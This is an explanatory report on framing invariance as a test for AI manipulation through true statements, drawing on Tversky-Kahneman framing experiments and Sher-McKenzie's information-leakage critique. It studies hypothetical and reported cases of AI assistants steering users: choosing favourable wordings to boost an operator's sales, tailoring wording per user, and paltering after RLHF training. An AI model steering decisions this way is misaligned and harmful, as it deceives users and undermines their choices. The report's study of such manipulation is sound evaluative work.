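# Framing invariance as a test for AI manipulation by true statements

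## What the test asks, and the terms it uses

The invariance test is a proposed way to judge how an AI system influences people's decisions when everything it tells them is true. An evaluator keeps the information the same, changes only the wording, and checks whether people decide differently. Under the proposal, a different decision counts as evidence of manipulation because the facts did not change.

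When a patient with a serious disease asks an AI assistant about a treatment, the assistant can answer that 80% of patients survive for five years after the treatment, or that 20% die within five years. Both answers are true, and each implies the other. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie describe experiments in which participants imagine having a terrible disease and must accept or refuse a treatment. Participants who read the survival rate are more likely to accept than those who read the mortality rate, a finding Sher and McKenzie call robust. An assistant that always gave the survival rate for treatments its operator sells could therefore raise sales, and someone who checked its answers for accuracy would find no errors.

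### Frames, equivalence and invariance

A frame is one way of wording or presenting given information, so "80% survive" and "20% die" are two frames for the same fact. Psychologists also use the word for something in the listener's mind. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a decision frame as the decision maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, which depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the decision maker's norms and habits. This report uses "frame" in the narrower sense because an AI controls only the formulation.

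A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by a change of frame. The patient's case is an example of attribute framing, which describes one quantity by either of two shares that add up to 100%. Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses.

Two statements are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. This covers more than swapped percentages. Reversing the order of two facts leaves the content intact, and Sher and McKenzie point out that every meaningful statement has infinitely many equivalents: a cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. Omitting a fact does not produce an equivalent statement. If the assistant gives the survival rate but leaves out a common side effect, the patient has less information than before, so a different decision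 would not be surprising.

The person who designs an experiment usually judges whether two descriptions are equivalent. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), a formal account of choice, does not require a decision maker to recognise that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" describe the same outcome. A patient who never does the subtraction may think they describe different outcomes. The invariance test still treats the two descriptions as equivalent, because its standard is what the sentences entail, whether or not a listener works it out.

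Description invariance is the principle, from the theory of rational choice, that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, list it among four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. They require that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference", and add that theorists usually assume this without stating it. For two descriptions to count as the same problem, the decision maker must be able to see, on reflection, that they are, which is slightly different from requiring logical equivalence. The two criteria agree in the patient's case, since anyone who thinks about it can get from 80 to 20.

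McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute the principle of framing invariance in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They argue that it rests on two hidden assumptions that often fail: that a rational person has a complete ranking of her options, and that the choice of frame gives her no relevant information.

### Deception and manipulation

In this report, deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it similarly but adds the condition that the system benefits. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines it more simply, as successfully claiming that something false is true or that something true is false. The definitions differ on whether true statements can deceive. Suppose an assistant tells a patient that no one has died during the operation, when many have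 died the next day. The assistant has claimed nothing false, but the patient will probably believe that the operation is safe, which is deception under this report's definition.

The survival answer is harder to fault. A patient who hears that 80% survive has a true belief and can calculate the death rate from it. The assistant has not deceived her unless the wording leads her to infer something false.

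Manipulation influences a decision in an objectionable way, even if the decision turns out well. Accounts differ on what makes the influence objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) identifies the fault as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) identifies it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people form judgments, and gives emotional framing as an example of influence that works independently of an argument's merits.

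Definitions of manipulation that require an intention fit AI poorly. As *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes, most people think that AI systems lack intentions, so an account of manipulation as intentional trickery is hard to apply when a system manipulates people without anyone intending it. The invariance test avoids this problem because an evaluator needs only the messages and the decisions that follow them.

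### The Asian disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from the 1981 article by Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, while another read the same cover story with the outcomes described as deaths.

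| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 respondents) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 of saving none: 28% chose it |
| Lives lost (155 respondents) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

The gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the sure programme. Each respondent saw only one version of the problem, in a brief classroom questionnaire about an imaginary case. Most chose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

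Their explanation turns on the reference point, the level that a person treats as normal or expected and against which she judges gains and losses. The talk of people saved suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, so that every survivor is a gain. The talk of deaths suggests one at which nobody dies. People's sensitivity diminishes as they move away from the reference point in either direction. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and the sure programme looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. By the same reasoning, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble now looks better. (This leaves out a second element of their theory, the weights that people give to probabilities.)

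Whether the two versions are equivalent depends on the cover story and on whether "200 people" is read as exactly 200. Sher and McKenzie treat the options as logically equivalent but cite researchers who disagree.

### The test in formal terms

Let *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ be true messages about one decision, each logically equivalent to all the others. The evaluator draws a separate random group from the same population for each message, shows every group its message, and records *p*(*a* | *m*ᵢ), the share of the group that chooses option *a* after message *m*ᵢ. The decision shift is the largest difference that any change of message makes to the share choosing any option:

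Δ = max over *a*, *i*, *j* of | *p*(*a* | *m*ᵢ) − *p*(*a* | *m*ⱼ) |

Perfect invariance means Δ = 0. Chance alone will produce some difference between finite groups, so the evaluator needs a margin below which a shift does not count.

In the Asian disease problem, Δ is 72% minus 22%, or 50 percentage points. It was smaller in a medical experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman recount in their 1986 paper. Respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. In the survival version, they read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years. The corresponding numbers for radiation were 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version instead gave the number dead by each point, which was 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was the choice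 of 18% of the 247 people who read the survival version and 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version, a decision shift of 26 points. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the framing than clinic patients.

Because Δ is a maximum, adding a message to the set can raise it but never lower it. Both experiments compared only two of an unlimited number of wordings. Sampling error aside, their results are therefore a lower bound on how far a speaker could move people by searching for the most effective equivalent wording.

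### One person or many, one answer or a habit

The formula describes a population, but the patient wants to know whether she would have chosen otherwise if the assistant had used the other wording. Nobody can observe this directly, since she can hear the news for the first time only once. The population figures do limit how likely it is, however. If the two Asian disease groups represent one population exactly, at least 50% of people would take the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die". So of the 72% who took the sure programme under "saved", at least 69% (50 out of 72) would have gambled under the other wording, which means the wording probably decided the choice for any one of them.

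The lung cancer figures are much less conclusive about individuals. By the same arithmetic, between 32% and 54% of the 82% who chose surgery after reading about survival would have chosen radiation after reading about mortality. The effect on the population is large, but the chance that a particular patient's choice depended on the wording is close to even. Δ can also be zero when the wording affects many people. If a change of wording pushes 30% of people towards surgery and another 30% away from it, the shares stay the same and the population passes the test, although 60% of its members would fail it individually.

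The result also depends on what is being tested. An evaluator who tests a single message asks whether people would have responded differently to an equivalent one. By that standard, "80% survive" and "20% die" both fail if people respond to them differently, and the result doesn't show which one is the distortion. An assistant that chose between the two at random would also fail.

Testing how an AI habitually chooses messages avoids this. The evaluator compares the decisions people make when the AI picks the wording with the decisions they would make if it were picked by some other rule. With the Asian disease figures, an assistant that always spoke of lives saved would lead 72% of people to choose the sure programme, while one that picked the wording by coin toss would lead 47% to choose it, a difference of 25 percentage points. The coin toss is only one possible baseline and would itself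 need to be justified. Counting how often an AI uses each wording is not enough, because an assistant could give survival rates for its operator's treatments and mortality rates for a competitor's, yet use both wordings equally often overall.

### Where the idea comes from

The test combines the invariance principle with a worry about steering people with true statements, and both predate current AI. Tversky and Kahneman gave a commercial example in 1981. When a proposal came up to pass some of the cost of processing credit cards on to shoppers, card industry representatives asked for the price difference to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". The prices are the same either way, but people are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount. Tversky and Kahneman end the article by remarking that, where framing influences how people experience consequences,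 adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act".

A version of the question about one person also arises in medical ethics. Philosophers disagree about whether a patient's consent is valid if she agreed to a treatment after hearing one description of it but might have refused after hearing an equivalent one. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that such consent is generally valid.

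Some recent work on AI applies invariance to the decisions of models. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, base a definition of manipulation on invariance, but their comments manipulate an AI model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven language models in the study gave different advice when the same probabilities were worded as gains than when they were worded as losses. The invariance test instead applies to a person's decision when an AI supplies the wording.

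Defenders of the test argue that rewording a statement without adding information gives a person no reason to change her mind, so if she does change it, something other than a reason moved her. Critics reply that a speaker's choice of words can itself be informative. Two logically equivalent statements are then not information equivalent, because a listener can infer different things from them that bear on her decision. Another objection is that rewording sometimes improves a decision, for instance by drawing attention to a risk the person had overlooked. Supporters of rival tests would instead ask, for example, whether the influence leaves the person with false beliefs, whether it bypasses her reasoning, or whether she would decide the same way with all the available relevant information and enough time to deliberate.

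## The case for judging influence by invariance

Description invariance is the least disputed of the four assumptions behind expected utility theory. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions by how compelling they are as rules for a rational person. Cancellation ranks lowest. It holds that a choice should depend only on the circumstances in which the options lead to different results, and many theorists had already rejected it. Transitivity comes next, and it holds that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Dominance is third, and it rules out choosing an option that is worse than another in some circumstances and better in none. Invariance ranks highest, and by their account every theorist accepted it.

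When experiments showed people violating cancellation or transitivity, some theorists dropped the violated principle and built a weaker theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists cannot do the same with invariance, because any theory of how people ought to choose needs it. Invariance applies even to people who never reflect on whether two descriptions fit the same problem.

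One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that violating invariance can lead people to choose a worse option. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In all, 73% took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, and only 3% chose the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the options were presented already added up, people always chose the better pair.

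Here an observer can tell, without knowing people's attitude to risk, that the presentation led them to a worse choice. Most framing effects are less clear. In the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, neither treatment has the better survival rate at every point in time, so a patient could reasonably choose either.

### From a rule for choosers to a test for speakers

Invariance is a rule for the person who chooses. A patient who accepts a treatment after hearing the survival rate, but would have refused it after hearing the death rate, violates the rule herself, and the speaker may have used the first words that came to mind. Defenders of the test therefore need an argument that connects her inconsistency to the speaker's conduct. It can go like this:

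1. The two messages state the same facts about the treatment.
2. Her reasons for accepting or refusing come from those facts, together with her own aims, which are the same in both cases.
3. If she would decide differently after the other message, the difference in her decision therefore has no reason behind it.
4. A speaker who picks a message because of that difference gets the decision he wants by something other than giving her reasons.

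Critics mostly dispute the second step, because the speaker's choice of words may give the listener relevant information. The fourth step also needs support, since an influence that isn't a reason could still be harmless. Such an influence is worrying because it lets the speaker's interests determine the outcome. If a change of wording can alter the listener's decision while the facts and her aims stay the same, and a seller chooses the wording, she ends up with whatever the seller prefers.

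*Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) studies sellers in this position. It treats a frame as something that the buyer encounters only at the point of sale and that doesn't affect what she gets from the product. Drawing on theories of cognition, Salant and Siegel expect a frame to make the product more attractive only temporarily. If so, the effect that led the buyer to choose the product wears off while she still has it, which would not happen with a good reason for buying.

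### A model of choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, give a formal model that makes the speaker's power explicit. In standard models of choice, a person picks one option from a set *A*. Salant and Rubinstein add a set of frames *F* and describe her behaviour by a function *c*(*A*, *f*), the option she picks from *A* when she sees it under frame *f*. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue, so the term covers much more than wording.

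For the invariance test, *F* is the set of equivalent messages. The options that the person would choose under at least one of them are

*C*(*A*) = { *x* : *c*(*A*, *f*) = *x* for some *f* in *F* }.

If *C*(*A*) contains a single option, she picks it whatever the wording, so a speaker can't change her decision by rewording the options. If it contains two, the speaker can use the wording to determine which one she picks.

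Sometimes a speaker has complete control over what a listener chooses. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and picks the product with the highest result. If one product has a weight of 5 and another a weight of 1, she picks the first after seeing one advertisement for each, but switches if she sees six for the second. An advertiser can get her to choose anything on offer, and someone who records her purchases but not the advertisements learns nothing about her preferences. Advertisements are not equivalent messages, but a person who responded to wording in this way would be just as easy to control.

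The model does not specify what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn that a frame cannot include anything relevant to a rational assessment of the options. In their example, a matchmaker chooses a husband for a particular woman. Her identity isn't a frame, because each match would be a different outcome with a different woman. An evaluator who puts "80% survive" and "20% die" into *F* has already assumed that the difference between them is irrelevant, which many critics deny.

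### What a ban on falsehoods leaves open

An alternative is to require AI systems to tell the truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard refers to likelihood because evaluators do not always know what is true. It includes feasibility because it would be unfair to penalise a system for an error it could not have avoided with the information it had or the technology of the day. The acceptable risk of falsehood can differ between uses, such as legal information and television recommendations.

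Evans and colleagues prefer the standard of negligent falsehoods partly because third parties can check compliance with it fairly easily. To judge a system by the harm it does, an evaluator would have to trace the consequences of its statements, and to judge it by its honesty, she would have to find out what it believes. When she checks for negligent falsehoods, she can ignore both why the system made a statement and how listeners react to it. But this means that "80% survive" passes, even if the assistant says it only because patients who hear it buy more treatments.

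Evans and colleagues recognize this gap and distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also means not using true statements to mislead or misdirect. They want AI systems to be broadly truthful but think this is too vague to serve as a standard. It is also unclear whether broad truthfulness would cover the patient's case, because she might not end up with any false belief.

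Critics of narrow standards reply that penalising false statements may only shift the harm to other methods of influence. Suppose a company trains an assistant to increase sales and penalises it for false statements. Training still rewards sales, so it will favour whatever else works, including a careful choice among true wordings. Users could even end up worse off, because if they learn that the assistant never lies, they may trust it more and be less wary of the methods it still uses. Lies are also sometimes exposed, which teaches people caution, whereas a fact-checker will find nothing wrong with a true survival rate.

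If an assistant were banned from lying, the amount of harm that shifted to other methods would depend on how well those methods work. The ban would help a lot if lies were much more effective than well-chosen truths, even if the assistant still had an incentive to manipulate. It would achieve little if the truths worked equally well, because the assistant might have used them anyway.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, provide some evidence that training can favour misleading truths. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, in a simulated shop where the assistant knows product features that the buyer cannot see. Paltering, their term for literally true statements that mislead, rose by 57.8% after training. They also estimated how much worse off buyers were when an answer contained each of four kinds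 of misleading language. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after it, making paltering the most harmful of the four, while the coefficient for unverified claims barely changed (−0.58 to −0.53).

This doesn't test displacement, because nobody penalised the models for lying, and false claims increased too. When one model had information that a product lacked the feature the buyer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8% before training. The trained models were also small and are now old. Liang and colleagues illustrate paltering with an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. That is an omission, so the invariance test wouldn't catch it either.

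Lying also seems to play a minor part when AI agents try to manipulate people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an experiment with 233 participants, fabricating information made up 3.9% of the strategies used in financial decisions and 1.9% in emotional ones. Adding gaslighting, denial and feigned innocence brings the totals to only 10.7% and 7.1%. The most common strategy in both settings was inducing pleasure, at 29.8% and 45.8%. A truthfulness standard would probably miss most of this manipulation. The invariance test would also miss much of it, since an agent that flatters someone is usually adding to the message, not just rewording it.

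Evans and colleagues propose their own remedy, truthfulness amplification, which lets users question the system. A user who suspects that a true answer is misleading can ask, for example, whether she would change her mind significantly if she researched the topic for a day. A false reply would violate the truthfulness standard, so a system that complies must either admit the problem or arouse suspicion by refusing to answer.

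The patient could ask, "Would I have decided differently if you had told me the death rate?" This question applies the invariance test to one person, so the two approaches could work together. But she is unlikely to think of the question if she hasn't noticed that the wording matters. And since nobody can observe what she would have done, it would be hard to prove that the assistant's reply was false.

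### No verdict on motives or on the right decision

An evaluator can apply the invariance test without knowing what the AI was trying to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by contrast, defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her, so the evaluator has to establish that the AI has an objective and that the user does not know it. That is easy in an experiment where the researchers gave the AI a secret goal, but harder for a commercial product. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how manipulation might emerge in such a product. The training objective may favour it, as when a recommender system maximises engagement, or a language model may imitate manipulative text in its training data. The invariance test measures the shift in the user's decision, which would be the same in either case.

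The evaluator also doesn't need to know which decision is best. Whether a patient should accept a risky treatment depends partly on what she cares about, which an outsider may be unable to find out. But if she has a settled preference, accepting and refusing can't both satisfy it. So if she would accept under one wording and refuse under another, one of the wordings leads her to act against her preference, and the evaluator can know this without knowing which one.

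Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make a related assumption when they infer a person's preference from her choice only if she would choose the same way under every frame they consider. They note that a bias that affects someone equally under all the frames will lead her to the same mistake each time. A choice can therefore pass the invariance test and still be a bad one.

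### Why equal averages can hide large effects

Suppose that 60% of patients accept a treatment after hearing one wording, and 60% accept it after hearing an equivalent one. The decision shift is zero, yet anywhere from 0% to 80% of patients could be deciding differently depending on which wording they hear.

To see why, let *s* be the share of patients who accept only after the first wording. Since 60% accept after the first wording, 60% − *s* accept whichever wording they hear. 60% also accept after the second wording, so another *s* must accept only after that one. The remaining 40% − *s* refuse either way.

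| How the patient responds | Share | Fewest switchers (*s* = 0) | Most switchers (*s* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts after either wording | 60% − *s* | 60% | 20% |
| Accepts only after the first | *s* | 0% | 40% |
| Accepts only after the second | *s* | 0% | 40% |
| Refuses after either wording | 40% − *s* | 40% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so *s* is at most 40%. The switchers are the two middle groups, and their combined share, 2*s*, is between 0% and 80%.

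Now suppose an AI knows how each patient would respond and wants as many as possible to accept. It gives every switcher the wording that makes her accept, so only patients who would refuse under either wording still refuse. Acceptance rises to 60% + *s*, which can be as high as 100%. An AI that wanted patients to refuse could use the same knowledge to lower acceptance to 60% − *s*, which can be as low as 20%.

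The AI can raise acceptance without perfect knowledge. If it picks the effective wording for a fraction *q* of the switchers, acceptance is 60% + *s*(2*q* − 1). Random guessing (*q* = 50%) leaves acceptance at 60%. With the largest possible number of switchers, picking the effective wording for three in four of them raises acceptance to 80%.

All of this requires the wordings to push some patients one way and some the other. Goldin and Reck use the term "frame monotonicity" for the opposite assumption, that a frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Under that assumption, equal averages would mean that nobody switches. In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when it has to ask permission, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. Exactly 25% of customers switch if monotonicity holds, but if it doesn't, the same arithmetic as above allows any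 figure between 25% and 95%.

Monotonicity seems a reasonable guess for defaults, since inertia favours whichever option requires no action. It is less obvious for wording. Mentioning the death rate might frighten one patient away from a treatment and persuade another that the assistant is candid. The averages alone can't show how common each response is.

They can't show what patients want either. Goldin and Reck prove that, without monotonicity, most people may prefer one option even though a majority chooses the other under each frame. In the example with 80% switchers, only the 20% who accept under both wordings have revealed a preference for the treatment. The other 80% might all prefer to refuse it, although a majority accepts under each wording.

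A printed leaflet can't exploit any of this because every reader gets the same words. In the past, communication could be personal or it could reach millions, and Evans and colleagues expect AI to make it do both. A conversational system could learn about each user and choose the statements most likely to convince her. Each patient would hear only one of the two wordings, and an evaluator who compared their average effects would find no difference. The evaluator could detect the effect by comparing the AI's choices with random ones, since 60% of patients would accept if a coin toss chose the wording and up to 100% would if the AI chose it.

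### Not every predictable effect is manipulation

Some people take the idea much further and argue that anyone who can reliably predict a listener's response cannot avoid manipulating her, since he foresees how anything he tells her will influence her. On this view, an AI that presents a true conclusion in slides instead of plain text is manipulating its audience if it expects the two formats to have different effects.

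This view implies that all communication by anyone who understands the audience is manipulative. A speaker has to use some format, and if he can predict the effect of each, he manipulates the listener whichever he picks. Silence doesn't help, because it has predictable effects too. Someone who warns a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed knows she will turn round, so he would also be manipulating her. If a definition of manipulation includes this warning, people can't use it to tell the influence they should worry about from the influence they want.

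The invariance test avoids this result by holding the content fixed. The driver turns round because of what she has learned about the bridge, and would do so under any clear wording of the warning. The speaker can predict her decision perfectly, but his choice of words can't change it. In Salant and Rubinstein's model, *C*(*A*) contains only one option.

The extreme view is harder to dismiss for people whose choice depends on the wording. If an AI knows that a patient will accept a treatment after one wording and refuse it after the other, using either one settles her decision, whatever the AI's motives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a similar difficulty in experiments, where any interaction with a system is likely to change the user, sometimes in ways she wants, so researchers need a baseline against which to measure manipulation. An AI that gives the patient either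 wording will affect her decision, but it can avoid choosing the wording to get a particular decision, for example by following the same rule for every treatment, regardless of which ones its operator sells.

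## The objection that a choice of wording carries information

A patient who hears that 20% of patients die within five years learns the death rate, and she also learns that the speaker chose to talk about deaths. Sher and McKenzie base their objection to description invariance on this second fact. If speakers tend to mention deaths when a treatment is deadlier than most, hearing about deaths is evidence that this one is, and a patient who becomes more reluctant has a reason to be. The argument for the invariance test relies on the assumption that her reasons come only from her aims and the facts that both messages state.

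Sher and McKenzie accept that equivalent statements, such as "80% survive" and "20% die", support the same conclusions, but they point out that this applies to someone who simply has the fact in her head. A real patient knows the survival rate only because somebody told her and she trusts him. "The doctor said that 80% survive" and "the doctor said that 20% die" are not equivalent, since either can be true without the other.

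### The Bayesian argument

Let *C* be a background condition that matters to the decision, for example that a 20% death rate is unusually high among treatments for this disease. The speaker describes the treatment either by its mortality or by its survival rate. After hearing "mortality", the patient should revise her odds on *C* by Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*C* | "mortality") / *P*(not-*C* | "mortality") = [*P*(*C*) / *P*(not-*C*)] × [*P*("mortality" | *C*) / *P*("mortality" | not-*C*)]

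If speakers say "mortality" more often when *C* holds, the last ratio is greater than 1, so hearing "mortality" makes *C* more likely. Because speakers use one word or the other, they must then say "survival" less often when *C* holds, so hearing "survival" makes *C* less likely.

Suppose the patient starts with a probability of 0.5 that the death rate is unusually high, and that speakers say "mortality" 60% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. After hearing "mortality", her probability should be

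(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

After hearing "survival", it should be

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

With either wording, the patient believes that 20% of people who have the treatment die, but she forms different beliefs about how this compares with other treatments. That difference matters if she could have one of those instead. If she already knows the usual death rate, she can't learn anything about it from the wording.

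In their 2006 article *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Otherwise, the speaker's choice "leaks" information. They replace description invariance, which requires the same decision whenever two descriptions are logically equivalent, with a weaker principle that requires it only when the descriptions are information equivalent. In their view, rationality does not require the stronger principle.

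### How speakers choose between frames

The Bayesian argument matters in practice only if speakers' wording varies with something relevant. According to the reference-point hypothesis, people tend to describe a proportion by whichever part is above its reference point, which can also be the level that part started from. Listeners pick up on this, often without realizing it.

Sher and McKenzie tested speakers by having them roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some people had a die with five black sides and one white, and would expect to roll about five blacks. Others had a die with five white sides and one black. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, which made surprising results more common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people with the mostly white die described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with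 the mostly black die.

By the formula, these figures mean that a listener who thinks the two dice equally likely, and hears that black came up three times out of six, should put the probability of a mostly white die at 70% (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)). If she hears instead that white came up three times out of six, she should put it at 21%. Neither colour is good or bad, so pleasant or unpleasant associations can't easily explain how the speakers chose which colour to mention.

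To test listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked participants to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups were now half full, but participants asked for a half-empty cup chose the one that had started full more often than those asked for a half-full cup. The same happened with cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full. Participants' answers to later questions indicated that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

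Some frames carry more information than others. McKenzie and colleagues recount 2003 experiments in which McKenzie and Nelson found that "half empty" led listeners to a stronger conclusion about a glass's earlier state than "half full" did. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the more unusual description. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* points to a related preference for naming the larger part of a whole. If doctors share this preference, they would say "80% survive" by default, and a patient should infer more from "20% die".

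Speakers' attitudes also affect which frame they choose. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, half the participants read about a brilliant research and development team and half about an incompetent one, with the same share of successful projects. When participants then described the team to a supervisor, they were much more likely to give the success rate rather than the failure rate if the team was brilliant. The brilliant team also took on harder projects, so there was no obvious reference point for its success rate. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a positive frame works as an implicit recommendation. Even a patient who knows the usual death rate could therefore learn from the doctor's wording what the doctor thinks of the treatment.

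### Whether these inferences cause framing effects

People might draw sensible inferences from a frame and still respond to it for some other reason. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tried to isolate the inferences. Their 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and read about a player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%". One group rated his value to the team from 0 to 10, with averages of 4.93 for the first wording and 3.42 for the second.

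A second group estimated the share of shots a typical player makes. Their estimates averaged 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed". Leong and colleagues gave each estimate to someone in a third group, where everyone also read the same description of the player, that he made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Those who received an estimate from the "made" condition rated him at 5.50, and those who received one from the "missed" condition rated him at 4.46.

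So the inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. This effect was about half the usual size (0.40 standard deviations against 0.81), although the difference was not statistically significant. The third group also saw an explicit estimate, while an ordinary listener has to think of the comparison herself and may give it less weight.

If framing effects come from guesses about what is typical, people who already know what is typical should be less susceptible. Leong and colleagues tested this online with 364 people, who rated a player's free throws and took a six-question basketball quiz. In their fitted model, the gap between the wordings was 2.27 points for people who got no questions right and 0.56 for people who got all six. The same people also rated a medical treatment, where the gap was about 2.4 points whatever their quiz score, so the basketball experts were not simply harder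 to influence. But in an unplanned analysis, this pattern appeared only among women. Men showed no framing effect in the basketball case at any level of knowledge.

Sher and McKenzie describe a similar result in a task with no product or treatment to evaluate. When people judge which observation best supports a hypothesis, they favour the one that the hypothesis mentions, so an equivalent rewording changes their answer. This is reasonable if people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, because seeing two rare things together is stronger evidence that they are related than seeing two common things together. When the experimenters used familiar examples and reminded participants which events were rare, the effect almost disappeared.

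### The weaker case for risky choices

There is much less evidence that wording carries information in risky-choice framing, as in the Asian disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed participants complete descriptions of the two programmes, with both the number saved and the number who die, and asked which they preferred. Participants then described the programmes to a committee, choosing "saved" or "die" for each outcome. Among those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described that programme by the lives saved. Among those who preferred the gamble, 48% did. A committee member who hears "200 people will be saved" therefore has some evidence that the speaker favours the sure programme.

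But participants tended to describe the gamble in a mixed way, giving both the chance that everyone is saved and the chance that everyone dies. In the original problem, the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, and the experiment doesn't show what a listener should infer from a description of that kind. Sher and McKenzie call their results preliminary and say they do not know whether risky-choice frames leak important information.

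McKenzie and colleagues still regarded the point as unestablished in 2025. To establish it, someone would have to explain why describing both options as gains gives the listener a reason to prefer one of them. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that completing the description of the sure option radically changes the effect, so people may also read something into what that description omits. Information leakage is therefore a good explanation of at least part of the effect of quoting survival rates rather than mortality rates, but it doesn't yet explain the 50-point shift in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

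### What the revised principle does to the test

Under the revised principle, an evaluator can't treat a shift in decisions between "80% survive" and "20% die" as a fault unless she knows what the choice of words tells the listener. This makes the test harder to run, because she can check logical equivalence by reading the two sentences, but information equivalence also depends on who is speaking and who is listening. The sentences may be information equivalent for a specialist who knows the usual death rates, but not for her patient. They may also be equivalent when a clerk reads them from a fixed form, but not when a doctor chooses his own words.

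Tversky and Kahneman's version of invariance depends on what people would accept on reflection, so it matters whether people think they should ignore the frame. In an unpublished experiment that McKenzie and colleagues report, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half the participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Some had first read an argument for invariance, an argument about information leakage, or both, but this made no significant difference.

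This is some evidence against the view that people want to follow invariance as a principle. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because people may reasonably trust a doctor's choice of words and distrust a salesman's.

### When an AI chooses the wording for its effect

Suppose an assistant always gives the survival rate for treatments that its operator sells, whether or not the death rate is unusually high. A patient who knew this would learn nothing from the wording and would keep her probability that the death rate is unusually high at 0.5. A patient who responds as she would to an ordinary speaker lowers it to 0.33. If the assistant describes 100 such treatments and 50 of them have unusually high death rates, patients who respond this way will expect only about 33 to have them.

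On this account, much of the influence that seemed to involve no false belief is deceptive. The patient draws an inference from the wording that would be sound with most speakers but is unsound here because of the assistant's policy. She may end up wrong about how the treatment compares with others, although every sentence she read was true. She is then like the patient who hears that nobody died during the operation and concludes that the operation is safe.

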